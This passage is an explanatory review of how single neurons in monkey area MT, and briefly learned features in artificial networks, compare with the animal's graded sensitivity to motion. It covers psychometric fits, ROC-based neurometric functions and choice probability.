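# Linking single neurons and learned features to graded behavioural sensitivity

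## What it means for one neuron or feature to account for graded behaviour

Graded behavioural sensitivity is the gradual improvement in an observer's accuracy as the evidence gets stronger. In the standard example, the observer, usually a trained monkey, watches a patch of flickering dots and reports whether they drift left or right. Some of the dots move together while the rest jump to random places. The experimenter varies the share that moves together, called the coherence, from trial to trial. At 0% coherence all the dots jump randomly and the monkey can only guess. Its accuracy rises smoothly with coherence, and at 100%, when all the dots move together, it hardly ever makes a mistake.

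Could a single nerve cell account for that climb? Gustav Fechner, who founded the measurement of sensation in the nineteenth century, distinguished the study of how sensations relate to stimuli from the study of how they relate to nervous activity, but he lacked the instruments for the second. *Mapping spikes to sensations* (2011), a review of later experiments on that second question, contrasts two views. Horace Barlow argued that the brain should represent a stimulus with as few active neurons as possible, whereas Charles Sherrington had pictured the brain as a "million-fold democracy" in which each cell counts for little. If Barlow was right, one well-chosen neuron might be nearly as sensitive as the whole animal.

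### Threshold and slope

In *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992) tested this with three rhesus monkeys. The monkey watched the dots for two seconds, then moved its eyes to one of two lights, one for each direction, and received a drop of water or juice if it was correct. At the coherences the monkeys found hard, almost no dot kept to the common direction for more than a couple of steps, so the monkey could not rely on following one dot and had to combine many brief motion signals from across the patch. Meanwhile, an electrode recorded one neuron in the middle temporal area (MT), a region of visual cortex where most cells respond best to one direction of motion.

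The curve of an observer's choices against the evidence level is the psychometric function. Britten and colleagues plotted the proportion of correct choices and fitted it with

p(x) = 1 − 0.5 · exp[−(x/α)^β],

where x is the coherence and p the probability of a correct answer. The parameter α is the threshold. Putting x = α gives 1 − 0.5/e, or about 0.82, so the threshold is the coherence at which the observer is right on 82% of trials. There is nothing special about 82%: it falls out of the formula, and experiments that ask whether a stimulus was present at all commonly use 50% detection. A low threshold means high sensitivity.

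The slope β determines how quickly performance rises from guessing to near-perfect as coherence increases. In one session the monkey had a threshold of 6.1% coherence and a slope of 1.17, and its fitted curve gives 68% correct at half the threshold and 95% at twice the threshold. In another session the slope was 2.15, which gives 60% and 99%. To account for the graded behaviour, a neuron has to match both parameters, because one with the right threshold but the wrong slope agrees with the animal only at the threshold coherence.

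The observer can also be an artificial network. *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains* fits the same kind of curve to the answers of one such network, MotionNet, on the same kind of display.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Percent correct depends on both how well an observer tells left from right and how willing it is to answer "right" when in doubt. Signal detection theory separates the two with a model in which each look at the dots produces a value on an internal scale of evidence. This value varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus is the same. Rightward motion tends to produce higher values than leftward motion, but the two distributions overlap. The observer answers "right" whenever the value exceeds a point on the scale called the criterion.

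Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the means of the two distributions, divided by their standard deviation. Nobody can observe the internal values of an animal, but choices are enough to estimate both quantities. Call the share of rightward trials on which the observer answers "right" its hits, and the share of leftward trials on which it answers "right" its false alarms. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

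d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)].

The number c is the criterion's position relative to the neutral point halfway between the distributions. A positive c means reluctance to answer "right". Both formulas assume normal distributions of equal spread. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas for the most common tasks.

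Take two observers who see the same dots at the same coherence, with left and right equally common:

| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| False alarms | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| z(hits) | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| z(false alarms) | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| c | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct answers | 84% | 74% |

Observer B's evidence is just as good, but it scores ten points lower because it needs more evidence before answering "right". Comparing a neuron with observer B by percent correct would therefore give the neuron an advantage that comes from B's stricter criterion.

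*Mapping spikes to sensations* describes a detection task with one blank stimulus and five signals of different strength. When all six are equally common, the best possible observer is right 84% of the time. When the blank appears on half of the trials, the best criterion shifts and accuracy drops to 75%, even though every stimulus is as discriminable as before. The review suggests that neglecting such effects may have led researchers to underestimate how sensitive their animals are, and so to overestimate how well neurons perform by comparison.

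Each coherence has its own d′ between leftward and rightward motion, and for an observer with a neutral criterion, the 82% threshold is the coherence at which d′ reaches about 1.8. The difference between criterion and sensitivity is easiest to see in a plot of the share of rightward choices against coherence, with leftward motion counted as negative. Moving the criterion slides the whole curve sideways, whereas a loss of sensitivity flattens it.

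### Neurons, units and features

A neuron is a biological cell, and its response in these experiments is usually the number of electrical impulses, or spikes, it fires while the stimulus is on. A unit is one element of an artificial network's layer, and its response is a single number called its activation. A feature is a learned direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of units whose value tracks some property of the input. Researchers look for features because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. A major cause is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines by the overlap between features. A layer that represents more features than it has dimensions cannot keep all their directions at right angles, so some features share units and interfere. A unit can also respond to several features that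 don't overlap, as when two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two units. A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo the mixing. It is a second network trained to reproduce a layer's activations through a much wider layer, with a penalty that keeps most of the wide layer inactive for any given input. In the version that *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes, training minimises the squared reproduction error plus a constant times the total activity of the wide layer. Each element of the wide layer then represents one candidate feature.

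Features learned by sparse autoencoders are only candidates for explaining graded behaviour. Shi and colleagues report that these autoencoders can split one feature of a network into several. They also cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Splitting is a particular problem for graded behaviour because, if an autoencoder divides one continuous quantity among several elements, each active over part of the range, no single element will trace the whole psychometric function.

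### Three claims in "accounts for"

Saying that a neuron, unit or feature accounts for a psychometric function can mean that it is sensitive enough (the sensitivity claim), that its fluctuations covary with the choices (the covariation claim), or that changing it changes the behaviour by the expected amount (the intervention claim). These claims require different experiments, and none of them implies the others.

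The sensitivity claim is that the neuron's responses separate the stimuli at least as well as the observer does. Someone who saw only those responses could then do the task as well as the animal, and the curve describing that person's performance is the neurometric function. In the session where the monkey's threshold was 6.1%, the neuron's was 4.4% with a slope of 1.30, and Britten and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two curves. In other sessions, the curves differed. One neuron had a threshold of 27.0%, while its monkey's was 3.1%. Another nearly matched its monkey's threshold (4.0% against 3.9%) but had a much shallower slope (0.79 against 1.36).

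A neuron can be sensitive enough even if no later stage of the brain uses its output. Its fluctuations then need not correlate with the animal's choices, and changing its activity need not alter them. The comparison also uses averaged responses and averaged judgements, as *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, a follow-up by the same group, acknowledges. These averages can agree even if the neuron's responses and the animal's judgements are unrelated on individual trials.

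The covariation claim concerns individual trials. When a monkey sees the same weak stimulus repeatedly, both the neuron's response and the monkey's answer vary. The claim holds if the neuron tends to fire more on trials when the monkey chooses the neuron's preferred direction. Choice probability measures how well the response predicts the choice. But a neuron that is too insensitive to support the behaviour, and has no influence on it, can still covary with the choices, because it may receive feedback from the decision or share its fluctuations with neurons that do influence the behaviour.

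There is evidence for both possibilities. *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions* describes an experiment by Purushothaman and Bradley in which monkeys discriminated directions of motion with thresholds of 1 to 2 degrees. Very few MT neurons were nearly that sensitive, yet across the population the responses still predicted the monkeys' choices slightly better than chance. Parker (2013), in *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas*, argues that the size of a neuron's choice-related signal mostly reflects how closely its activity follows that of the neurons around it, and is not a reliable guide to the neuron's own contribution. As evidence of signals from the decision, *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* reports choice-related activity in one monkey's primary visual cortex, with timing that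 strongly suggests feedback.

Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, made covariation a condition that any set of neurons must meet to remain a candidate for supporting a judgement. Parker later called this a weak test but an important minimal requirement. That seems right for a set of neurons, but it is less clear for one neuron among thousands, whose contribution could be too small to produce measurable covariation.

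The intervention claim is that adding to, removing or silencing the neuron's activity changes the choices by as much as expected from its normal responses. Changing a neuron can change behaviour even if the neuron cannot distinguish the stimuli and its natural fluctuations are not correlated with the choices, because it may supply a general drive that other neurons need. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, considered this possibility after they destroyed a small part of MT and one monkey's motion thresholds rose to between three and eight times their former level. MT might still be sending only a steady, unspecific drive to another area that held the real directional signals, so they went on to record from MT neurons and to stimulate them.

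The words "by the expected amount" are important here. If a given increase in coherence produces a known number of extra spikes, then adding that many spikes artificially should have the same effect as that increase. Newsome and colleagues expressed the effect of electrical stimulation as an equivalent change in coherence. A weak current shifted the monkey's choices as much as an additional 7.7% of coherent dots would have in one experiment, and 20.1% in another. These currents drove clusters of neurons, so the figures do not measure what any one cell contributes. A moved criterion also shifts the curve sideways, as with observer B above, so an experimenter has to rule out that the intervention simply made one answer more attractive.

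Research on artificial networks makes similar distinctions. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels and warn that the levels do not form a chain of implications. Accurately decoding a feature's value from the activations supports a second-level claim, which is close to the sensitivity claim but lacks the comparison with the network's own performance. Interventions enter at the fifth level, where removing or adding the feature must change behaviour through the pathway claimed for it. The sixth level involves predicting changes that the account was never fitted to, which is closer to "by the expected amount". None of the levels tests whether a feature varies with the network's answers when the evidence level stays the same.

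When many neurons are involved, the relationship between the three claims also depends on noise correlation and read-out weights. Noise correlation is the tendency of two neurons to respond above or below their averages together across repeats of the same stimulus. Read-out weights describe how much each neuron contributes to the decision. A neuron with a weight of zero can still predict choices if it shares noise with neurons whose weights are large. If every neuron's noise were independent, a brain that averaged over many sensitive neurons would be far more sensitive than any one of them. But Britten and colleagues found that MT neurons were typically about as sensitive as the monkey itself, so the decision might draw on either a few neurons with independent noise or a much larger pool whose noise is partly shared.

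## Comparing a neuron's threshold with the animal's on the same trials

In most comparisons before 1989, single neurons appeared less sensitive than observers. Parker and Newsome describe a 1983 study in which Tolhurst and colleagues showed drifting stripes to anaesthetised cats and monkeys and recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1). The neurons needed more contrast to signal the stripes than people and monkeys had needed in earlier behavioural tests, and their performance improved more gradually as contrast increased. Most experiments on orientation, position and fine detail gave similar results, with only the best neurons approaching the observer's sensitivity.

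The neurons were at a disadvantage, though, because a visual neuron responds only to one patch of the scene, its receptive field. Stripes that extend beyond that patch give the observer evidence that the neuron doesn't receive. When Hawken and Parker tested people in 1990 with patterns cut down to roughly the shape of V1 receptive fields, much of the gap in thresholds disappeared and the average slopes agreed. But they were still comparing human observers with monkey neurons. Vogels and Orban, also in 1990, measured both neurons and behaviour in the same monkeys, but as Britten and colleagues point out, they did not fit the stimulus to the neuron.

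Newsome, Britten and Movshon (1989), in *Neuronal correlates of a perceptual decision*, removed both mismatches by recording from MT neurons while the monkey judged the same dots and by adjusting the dots to suit each neuron. Most neurons were at least as sensitive and reliable as the monkeys. According to the 1990 account by Newsome and colleagues, this first sample was 60 neurons from two monkeys, and 76% of the neurons had thresholds within a factor of two of the monkey's. The 1992 study enlarged the sample to 216 neurons in three monkeys.

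Measuring both thresholds on the same trials matters because both change over time. The monkeys' thresholds rose whenever conditions changed during training, a monkey that has drunk enough may stop trying, and a neuron's responsiveness drifts. If the two thresholds were measured on different days, any of these changes could create or hide a difference between them.

### Fitting the task to the neuron

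Britten and colleagues first isolated one neuron's spikes. They mapped its receptive field, usually with a moving bar, and gave the patch of dots the same size and position. Then they found the direction and speed that drove the neuron best, often by listening to its spikes over a loudspeaker. During the task, the dots moved at that speed in either the neuron's preferred direction or the opposite one, called the null direction.

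The task changed from neuron to neuron. The patch was 2.5 to 20 degrees of visual angle across, and the speed ranged from 0.4 to 28.4 degrees per second. The monkeys needed four to six months of training to cope with this variety, because practice with one arrangement carried over poorly to the next. By the end, their thresholds were comparable to people's.

A full block had 15 trials in each direction at each of six to ten coherences, in random order. When the recording stayed stable, the experimenters collected up to 90 trials per stimulus. On every trial, they recorded the monkey's answer and the number of spikes the neuron fired during the two seconds of motion.

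### From spike counts to a neurometric function

Spike counts and the animal's answers are different kinds of data, so the experimenters had to turn the counts into a proportion of correct choices. For example, the neuron with a threshold of 4.4% coherence has two histograms of spike counts at each coherence, one for preferred motion and one for null motion, with 60 trials in each. The two histograms barely overlap at 12.8% coherence and are practically the same at 0.8%.

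Suppose someone sees only the spike count and answers "preferred" whenever it exceeds some number k. The hit rate is the share of preferred-direction trials with more than k spikes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of null-direction trials with more than k spikes. Britten and colleagues raised k from 0 to 120 in steps of one spike and plotted the hit rate against the false-alarm rate, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts in the top right corner, where nearly every trial exceeds k, and ends in the bottom left, where none does. It runs along the diagonal when the spike-count histograms for the two directions overlap completely, and bends towards the top left corner as they separate.

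The area under this curve has a simple meaning. Each of the 60 null trials accounts for a strip of the plot 1/60 wide. Ignoring ties, the strip's height is the share of preferred trials with more spikes than that null trial. Adding up the strips gives the probability that a randomly chosen preferred response is larger than a randomly chosen null response, with ties counting half:

A = P(R_pref > R_null) + ½ · P(R_pref = R_null).

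Invented counts of 12, 9 and 7 spikes for preferred motion and 8, 6 and 5 for null motion give nine pairs of one preferred and one null count. The preferred count is larger in eight of them, so the area is 8/9, or 0.89. The method doesn't assume any shape for the histograms, which is useful because spike counts often do not follow a normal distribution.

For the real neuron, the area was 0.99 at 12.8% coherence and 0.51 at 0.8%. Plotting the areas against coherence gives the neurometric function. Britten and colleagues fitted it with the same formula they used for the monkey's choices, so the neuron and the monkey each have a threshold and a slope. A statistical test rejected the fit for only 2 of the 216 neurons.

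### The imagined antineuron

The area under the ROC curve is the probability of success when comparing two spike counts, but each trial recorded only one. The other count is assigned to a hypothetical "antineuron", which is identical to the recorded neuron except that it prefers the opposite direction. When the dots move in the neuron's preferred direction, they move in the antineuron's null direction, so both counts can be drawn from the recorded neuron's two histograms, one for each direction of motion. The decision is the preferred direction of whichever cell fires more.

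The anatomy of MT supports this comparison. More than 90% of MT neurons are selective for direction, and MT represents every direction at each point of the visual field, so neurons with opposite preferences exist. The observer also does not need to know the right criterion in advance, because it compares the two counts with each other.

It does make the neuron look better, however, and signal detection theory shows by how much. Assume normal distributions of equal spread, and let d′ be the distance between the neuron's preferred and null responses. Subtracting one independent count from the other gives a difference whose standard deviation is √2 times that of either count, so

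A = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion (it is the inverse of z). An area of 0.82 requires a d′ of about 1.3. An observer with the same neuron, no antineuron and the best possible criterion would be correct with probability Φ(d′/2), which is only 74%. To reach 82%, this observer would need a d′ of 1.8.

If d′ grows in proportion to coherence, leaving out the antineuron raises every neuronal threshold by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The example neuron's threshold would rise from 4.4% to 6.2%, so it would be about equal to the monkey's 6.1% instead of below it. The calculation also assumes that the noise in the two cells is independent. If real neurons with opposite preferences fluctuate together, as they may, the subtraction would cancel some of the noise and the pair would do better than the area suggests.

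### The results for 216 neurons

Six sessions from the 1992 study show how much the comparison varied:

| Neuron's threshold | Monkey's threshold | Ratio | Neuron's slope | Monkey's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 6.1% | 0.7 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| 23.0% | 17.8% | 1.3 | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| 14.8% | 3.7% | 4.0 | 1.49 | 1.68 |
| 4.7% | 13.0% | 0.4 | 1.58 | 2.15 |
| 4.0% | 3.9% | 1.0 | 0.79 | 1.36 |
| 27.0% | 3.1% | 8.7 | 1.81 | 0.91 |

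Britten and colleagues tested whether one curve fitted to both the neuron's and the animal's data did significantly worse than two separate curves. For 109 of the 216 neurons, it did not. Among the other 107, the threshold explained the difference in 78 cases and the slope in 10. In the remaining 19, neither was enough by itself.

Two curves can differ even when a test finds no difference, especially with only 15 trials at each point, so the ratios across the whole sample are more informative. The neuron's threshold averaged 1.19 times the monkey's (geometric mean), with averages of 0.89, 1.21 and 1.51 in the three animals. The slope ratios averaged 0.995 and varied less than the threshold ratios.

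The agreement in slope is the more robust of the two results, because anything that multiplies d′ by the same factor at every coherence, as the antineuron does, shifts the neurometric function along a logarithmic coherence axis without changing its shape. But this also makes the agreement less informative. It indicates that the neuron's reliability and the monkey's grow with coherence in much the same way, which many different arrangements of neurons would produce.

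Some neurons, surprisingly, did better than the monkey. In the session where the neuron's threshold was 4.7% and the monkey's was 13.0%, Britten and colleagues thought it unlikely that the monkey was badly practised or had lost motivation because it was no longer thirsty. An unmotivated animal makes careless mistakes even on easy trials, which flattens its curve, but this monkey's curve was steep and it was nearly perfect at high coherences. Their monkeys' thresholds also usually resembled those of people under the same conditions, which suggests the animals were well practised. They concluded that the monkey could have improved considerably if it had been able to monitor that neuron and its antineuron and count spikes as accurately as a computer.

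### How long to count

All these neuronal thresholds are based on spikes counted over two full seconds. If the monkey decided after half a second and waited out the rest, the analysis counted spikes for four times as long as the monkey took to decide. When a neuron's noise is independent from moment to moment, d′ grows with the square root of the counting time, so counting for four times as long would halve the neuron's threshold.

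Britten and colleagues knew of this risk. They recomputed the neurometric functions with shorter windows, and the neuronal thresholds rose as expected. They also tested two of the monkeys and two people with shorter displays. All four did better with longer viewing, so Britten and colleagues concluded that the two-second window was legitimate. That conclusion is open to doubt because each display length had its own block of trials and its own long period of practice. The control therefore shows that monkeys can benefit from extra time, but not how long they collected evidence on a typical trial of the original experiment. A monkey that stops collecting evidence once it has enough would finish early on many trials and still benefit from a longer display on the others.

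In 2009, Newsome's laboratory addressed the problem by letting two new monkeys answer whenever they were ready. The dots vanished as soon as the monkey's eyes left the central point, and the experimenters calculated the neuron's firing rate only up to that moment. At 0% coherence, one monkey took 674 milliseconds on average and the other took 585. Both were faster when the motion was stronger. The rest of the design closely followed the 1992 study, including the fitted stimulus, the rule for choosing neurons and the antineuron.

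| | Monkey T | Monkey D |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 85 | 30 |
| Monkey's mean threshold | 18.1% | 25.8% |
| Neurons' mean threshold | 51% | 56% |
| Average ratio, neuron to monkey (geometric mean) | 2.67 | 2.19 |
| Neuron and monkey significantly different | 67 | 24 |
| Of these, neuron less sensitive | 65 | 23 |

The typical neuron was now two to three times less sensitive than the monkey. The shorter counting window can explain most of this difference. Cutting the window from 2 seconds to 0.6 should raise a neuron's threshold by a factor of about 1.8, which would raise the old ratio of neuronal to behavioural threshold from 1.19 to about 2.2. Both monkeys also had fairly high thresholds compared with the 1992 animals, but this cannot explain the result, because a monkey performing below its ability makes the neurons look more sensitive by comparison.

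The reaction-time ratios are therefore the better estimate of how one MT neuron compares with the whole animal over the time the animal takes to decide. They may still slightly overstate the neuron's sensitivity, because up to 300 milliseconds of a reaction can go into preparing the eye movement after the decision, and spikes from that period come too late to affect the choice. However, excluding parts of that period did not qualitatively change the results.

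The experimenter must also choose which feature of a neuron's firing to measure. In the part of the cortex that receives touch signals, Mountcastle and colleagues recorded neurons that fire in short bursts, one per cycle of a probe vibrating against the skin. Parker and Newsome explain that the candidate signal for telling two vibration frequencies apart was the time between bursts, at least below 100 cycles per second. A neurometric function built on total spike counts would therefore have tested the wrong signal. Judged by the timing of their bursts, the most sensitive neurons were good enough to support the observers' performance.

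### Matched stimuli and selected neurons

Fitting the stimulus to the neuron lets the neuron perform at its best, but it can make the monkey's task harder. Monkeys generally had their highest thresholds when the neuron's preferred stimulus was tiny, far from the centre of gaze or moving very fast. The two curves matched in the session with thresholds of 23.0% and 17.8%, but that session probably used one of these stimuli, which were hard for the monkey.

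A badly fitted stimulus has a larger effect in the other direction, making the neuron look less sensitive. Newsome's laboratory recorded 150 neurons while the monkeys judged motion along an axis at an angle to the neuron's preferred direction. The neurons' performance fell as the angle grew. For neurons whose preferred direction was 67.5 to 90 degrees from the axis, the average area under the ROC curve was about 0.7 even at 96% coherence. The average neuron in that group never reaches the 82% criterion, so it has no measurable threshold, although it might match the monkey if the dots moved along its preferred axis.

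Britten and colleagues also selected the 216 neurons in their 1992 sample from 569 that they screened. They lost most of the others because the recording did not last long enough. They rejected a minority because the neuron did not respond to the dots, or because its responses to fully coherent motion in the two directions overlapped. The overlap criterion removed neurons that would have had very poor thresholds, but it excluded few cells, and the direction selectivity of the remaining neurons resembled that of random MT samples from other laboratories.

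The choice of stimulus affected the average neuronal threshold more than the choice of cells did. In a simulation, Britten and colleagues weakened each neuron's response to coherence by a random factor, down to a tenth of its measured strength, to imitate neurons that prefer other directions or speeds. The average single neuron's threshold was then more than twice the monkey's. The near-equality between neuronal and behavioural thresholds reported in 1992 therefore holds for neurons tested with their ideal stimulus, but a given patch of dots will be less than ideal for most of the MT neurons that respond to it.

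The noise that limits the neuron and the monkey arises inside the animal. Randomness in the dots could have limited both equally, because the noise dots happen to drift left or right on some trials, and this would have made the match between their thresholds trivial. But when the experimenters repeated exactly the same pattern of dots on every trial of a given stimulus, for 56 neurons, neither the neurons nor the monkeys performed any differently.

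### Whether the most sensitive neurons set the threshold

Research on touch produced an influential explanation of why single neurons can match an observer. In the 1960s and 1970s, Mountcastle's group measured how strongly a probe had to vibrate before people and monkeys could feel it, at frequencies from a few cycles per second to several hundred. They also recorded from single nerve fibres in anaesthetised monkeys. Quickly adapting fibres were most sensitive to slow vibrations, while fibres ending in Pacinian corpuscles were most sensitive to fast ones. At each frequency, the observers were about as sensitive as the best fibres, so on a plot of threshold against frequency, the observers' curve ran along the bottom edge of the fibre thresholds.

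This became the lower envelope principle, which holds that the most sensitive neurons available set the observer's threshold and the rest have little influence. The deciding neuron can differ from trial to trial. A vibration that mixes slow and fast components might trigger a quickly adapting fibre on one trial and a Pacinian fibre on the next, and either is enough for detection. On this view, a larger stimulus is also easier to detect because it reaches more neurons, which raises the chance that at least one will respond strongly enough.

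By contrast, Darian-Smith and colleagues found that single cooling fibres in monkeys were substantially less sensitive than people were to the same thermal probe. The probe covered the receptive fields of about 50 to 70 fibres, so the observer again had more information than the neuron. They calculated that people performed as if averaging about 16 fibres with independent noise.

The lower envelope principle predicts that the monkey should be about as sensitive as the best MT neurons, with hardly any neuron more sensitive than the monkey. The two-second data contradict this, since in one of the three animals even the average neuron was more sensitive than the monkey. The reaction-time data fit the prediction much better. Only 3 of the 115 neurons were significantly more sensitive than the monkey, while 88 were less sensitive and 24 were indistinguishable from it.

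That fit is weaker support than it looks, because a monkey that combined many mediocre neurons would produce the same pattern. Parker and Newsome illustrate this with a 1997 study of contrast and spatial frequency by Geisler and Albrecht. The best V1 neurons matched the observers' thresholds closely, as the lower envelope principle predicts. But a model that combined all the recorded neurons predicted the thresholds equally well, once Geisler and Albrecht allowed for some loss of information. Comparing thresholds therefore cannot show whether the brain relies on its best neurons or combines many.

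### Sufficient information and its use

A match in both threshold and slope supports the sensitivity claim for a neuron paired with its antineuron, and it rules out the old view that single cortical neurons are hopelessly unreliable. Two results from the 1992 study show that the match reveals little about whether the monkey uses the information.

Britten and colleagues measured 86 neurons a second time while the monkey only had to look at a central point. The colour of the point signalled that there was nothing to judge, and no lights appeared for the answer. The neurons' thresholds were the same on average as during the task, and the two sets were highly correlated (r = 0.85). The experimenters could not entirely rule out that the monkey went on judging the motion. If it did not, the neurons were carrying just as much information when the monkey had no use for it.

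Across the 216 sessions, the correlation between the neuron's threshold and the monkey's was only 0.29, and most of that came from differences between the three animals. The identity of the monkey, together with the size, position and speed of the stimulus, explained 44% of the variance in the monkeys' thresholds, and adding the neuron's threshold explained another 2%. If the monkeys had relied on whichever neuron the electrode happened to find, they should have done badly in sessions with an insensitive neuron. But in the session where the neuron's threshold was 27.0%, the monkey was almost nine times as sensitive as the neuron, so it must have been relying on other neurons.

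## Do a neuron's fluctuations predict the choice?

According to the covariation claim, a neuron fires more on trials when the monkey chooses the neuron's preferred direction, even if the stimulus is the same. Britten and colleagues tested this in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (1996). They reanalysed the 216 neurons from their 1992 study and added 83 new ones, for a total of 299 neurons from four monkeys.

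### Sorting the trials by choice

The calculation is the ROC analysis that produced the neurometric function, but the two histograms of spike counts now come from a single stimulus. One holds the counts from trials that ended in a "preferred" choice and the other holds the counts from trials that ended in a "null" choice. The area under the ROC curve is the choice probability:

CP = P(R_pref choice > R_null choice) + ½ · P(R_pref choice = R_null choice).

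A choice probability of 0.5 means the spike count does not help predict the choice. A value of 1 means the neuron fired more before every "preferred" choice than before any "null" choice, and a value below 0.5 means it tended to fire more before "null" choices. One neuron had choice probabilities of 0.57 at 6.4% coherence in its preferred direction, 0.78 at 0% coherence and 0.75 at 6.4% coherence in the null direction.

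The method only works for stimuli on which the monkey makes some mistakes. Britten and colleagues used only stimuli with at least three correct and three incorrect answers, which rules out strong motion. Few trials remain for each stimulus. Combining them across stimuli gives a larger sample, but with raw spike counts it can produce a choice probability above chance even when the neuron's fluctuations have nothing to do with the choice. Suppose such a neuron fires about 40 spikes for weak preferred motion and about 30 for weak null motion, with no overlap. If the monkey is right 80% of the time, 80% of its "preferred" choices come from the 40-spike stimulus, compared with 20% of its "null" choices. The combined choice probability is then 0.80, only because the stimulus affects both the neuron's firing and the monkey's choice.

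To avoid this, Britten and colleagues standardised the counts within each stimulus before combining them:

z = (spike count − mean count for that stimulus) / standard deviation for that stimulus.

This removes the difference between stimuli but leaves the order of the counts within each stimulus unchanged, so each stimulus keeps its own choice probability. Combining the stimuli makes sense only if choice probability is roughly the same at every coherence. They found no significant effect of coherence on choice probability.

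They then used a permutation test to check whether a choice probability differed from chance. They shuffled the monkey's answers among the trials 2,000 times, which kept the spike counts and the number of each answer the same but removed any link between count and answer. They counted the real choice probability as significant if it fell outside the central 95% of the values from the shuffled data. Like the ROC area, the test doesn't require the histograms to have a particular shape.

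### What a choice probability of 0.55 means

| Motion | Neurons | Individually significant | Pooled choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred direction | 296 | 85 (29%) | 0.557 |
| 0% coherence | 287 | 70 (24%) | 0.553 |
| Null direction | 293 | 74 (25%) | 0.534 |

The pooled values combine the standardised counts of all the neurons. All three differed reliably from 0.5, and the null-direction value was reliably lower than the other two. Of the individually significant values, 84% were above 0.5. On average, the neurons fired about 7% more spikes on trials when the monkey chose their preferred direction.

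A choice probability of 0.55 is a weak relationship. Suppose a monkey sees the same stimulus on two trials and makes a different choice on each. Someone who always guessed that the trial with more spikes ended in the neuron's preferred choice would be right 55% of the time. If the spike counts are normally distributed, the averages for the two choices differ by only 0.18 standard deviations. With the spike count from just one trial, the best guess would be right about 53.5% of the time if the monkey made both choices equally often.

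Britten and colleagues concluded that the choice probabilities they measured are too low for a decision based on very few neurons. Suppose the monkey decided at 0% coherence by comparing one neuron with its antineuron, and that the two had independent noise. On a trial that ended in the neuron's preferred choice, the neuron must have fired more than the antineuron, and on a trial that ended in the other choice, it must have fired less. Ignoring ties, six of the 24 possible orderings of the four spike counts from two such trials satisfy this, and in five of those six the neuron fired more on the trial that ended in its preferred choice. The choice probability would therefore be 5/6, or 0.83, which is much higher than the measured values. From the choice probabilities for null motion, they also inferred that the monkey compares groups of neurons with different preferences, rather than simply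 attending to whichever neurons are most active.

Measuring such a weak effect in one neuron takes many trials. With 100 trials of each choice, the standard error of a choice probability near 0.5 is about 0.04. For a neuron with a true value of 0.55, about 250 trials of each choice would give an even chance of a significant result. Britten and colleagues calculated each neuron's choice probability separately from odd and even trials. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.505, so neurons do differ from each other, but the estimates are noisy. They judged that most values above 0.7 or 0.8 were largely due to chance.

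### Unequal numbers of each choice

Estimates become even noisier when the stimulus or a bias leads the monkey to make one choice much more often than the other. With 200 trials, the standard error rises from 0.04 to 0.07 when the choices split 180 to 20 instead of 100 to 100.

Kang and Maunsell (2012), in *Potential confounds in estimating trial-to-trial correlations between neuronal response and behavior*, found that combining standardised counts from different stimuli underestimates choice probability when the monkey makes one choice more often than the other. Standardisation subtracts each stimulus's mean count, which lies closer to the average for the more common choice. Suppose the neuron's average count is higher by δ before "preferred" choices, and the monkey makes that choice on 90% of trials with one stimulus and 10% with another. Most "preferred" trials then come from the first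 stimulus, where they average only 0.1δ above zero after standardisation, and most "null" trials come from the second, where they average only 0.1δ below zero. In the combined data, the difference between the choices shrinks from δ to 0.36δ, and a true choice probability of 0.55 is estimated as about 0.52.

One precaution is to leave out stimuli with very unequal choices. *A Leaky-Integrator Model as a Control Mechanism Underlying Flexible Decision Making* excluded conditions in which monkeys chose "up" on fewer than a quarter or more than three quarters of trials. With two stimuli at those limits, the difference would shrink by only 25%. Another is to subtract the midpoint between the averages for the two choices instead of the mean of all trials. The 1996 value for 0% coherence is less prone to this problem than the other two because it involves only one stimulus per neuron.

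Even a perfect estimate would depend on how often the monkey makes each choice. Haefner (2018), in *A note on choice and detect probabilities*, assumed that the monkey answers "preferred" whenever a weighted sum of the neurons' responses exceeds a threshold. When one answer is rare, it takes an unusually extreme sum to produce it, so the neuron's counts on those trials are also more unusual. If p is the share of "preferred" choices, the distance of the choice probability from 0.5 grows by a factor of about

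h(p) = exp(−½[z(p)]²) / [4p(1 − p)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations, as before. The factor is 1 for equal choices, 1.06 at 75% and 1.22 at 90%. A choice probability of 0.55 would therefore rise to about 0.56 when the monkey makes one choice on 90% of trials. Haefner suggested using this pattern to test whether sensory neurons drive decisions. But Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner, in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, derived the same factor without assuming that the neurons influence the decision. It also applies if the decision influences the neurons, provided that the choice depends on a continuous quantity crossing a threshold. They found preliminary evidence of the pattern in the 1996 data. This supports the threshold, but it is no evidence of which way the influence runs.

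### Moving the dots and rotating the task

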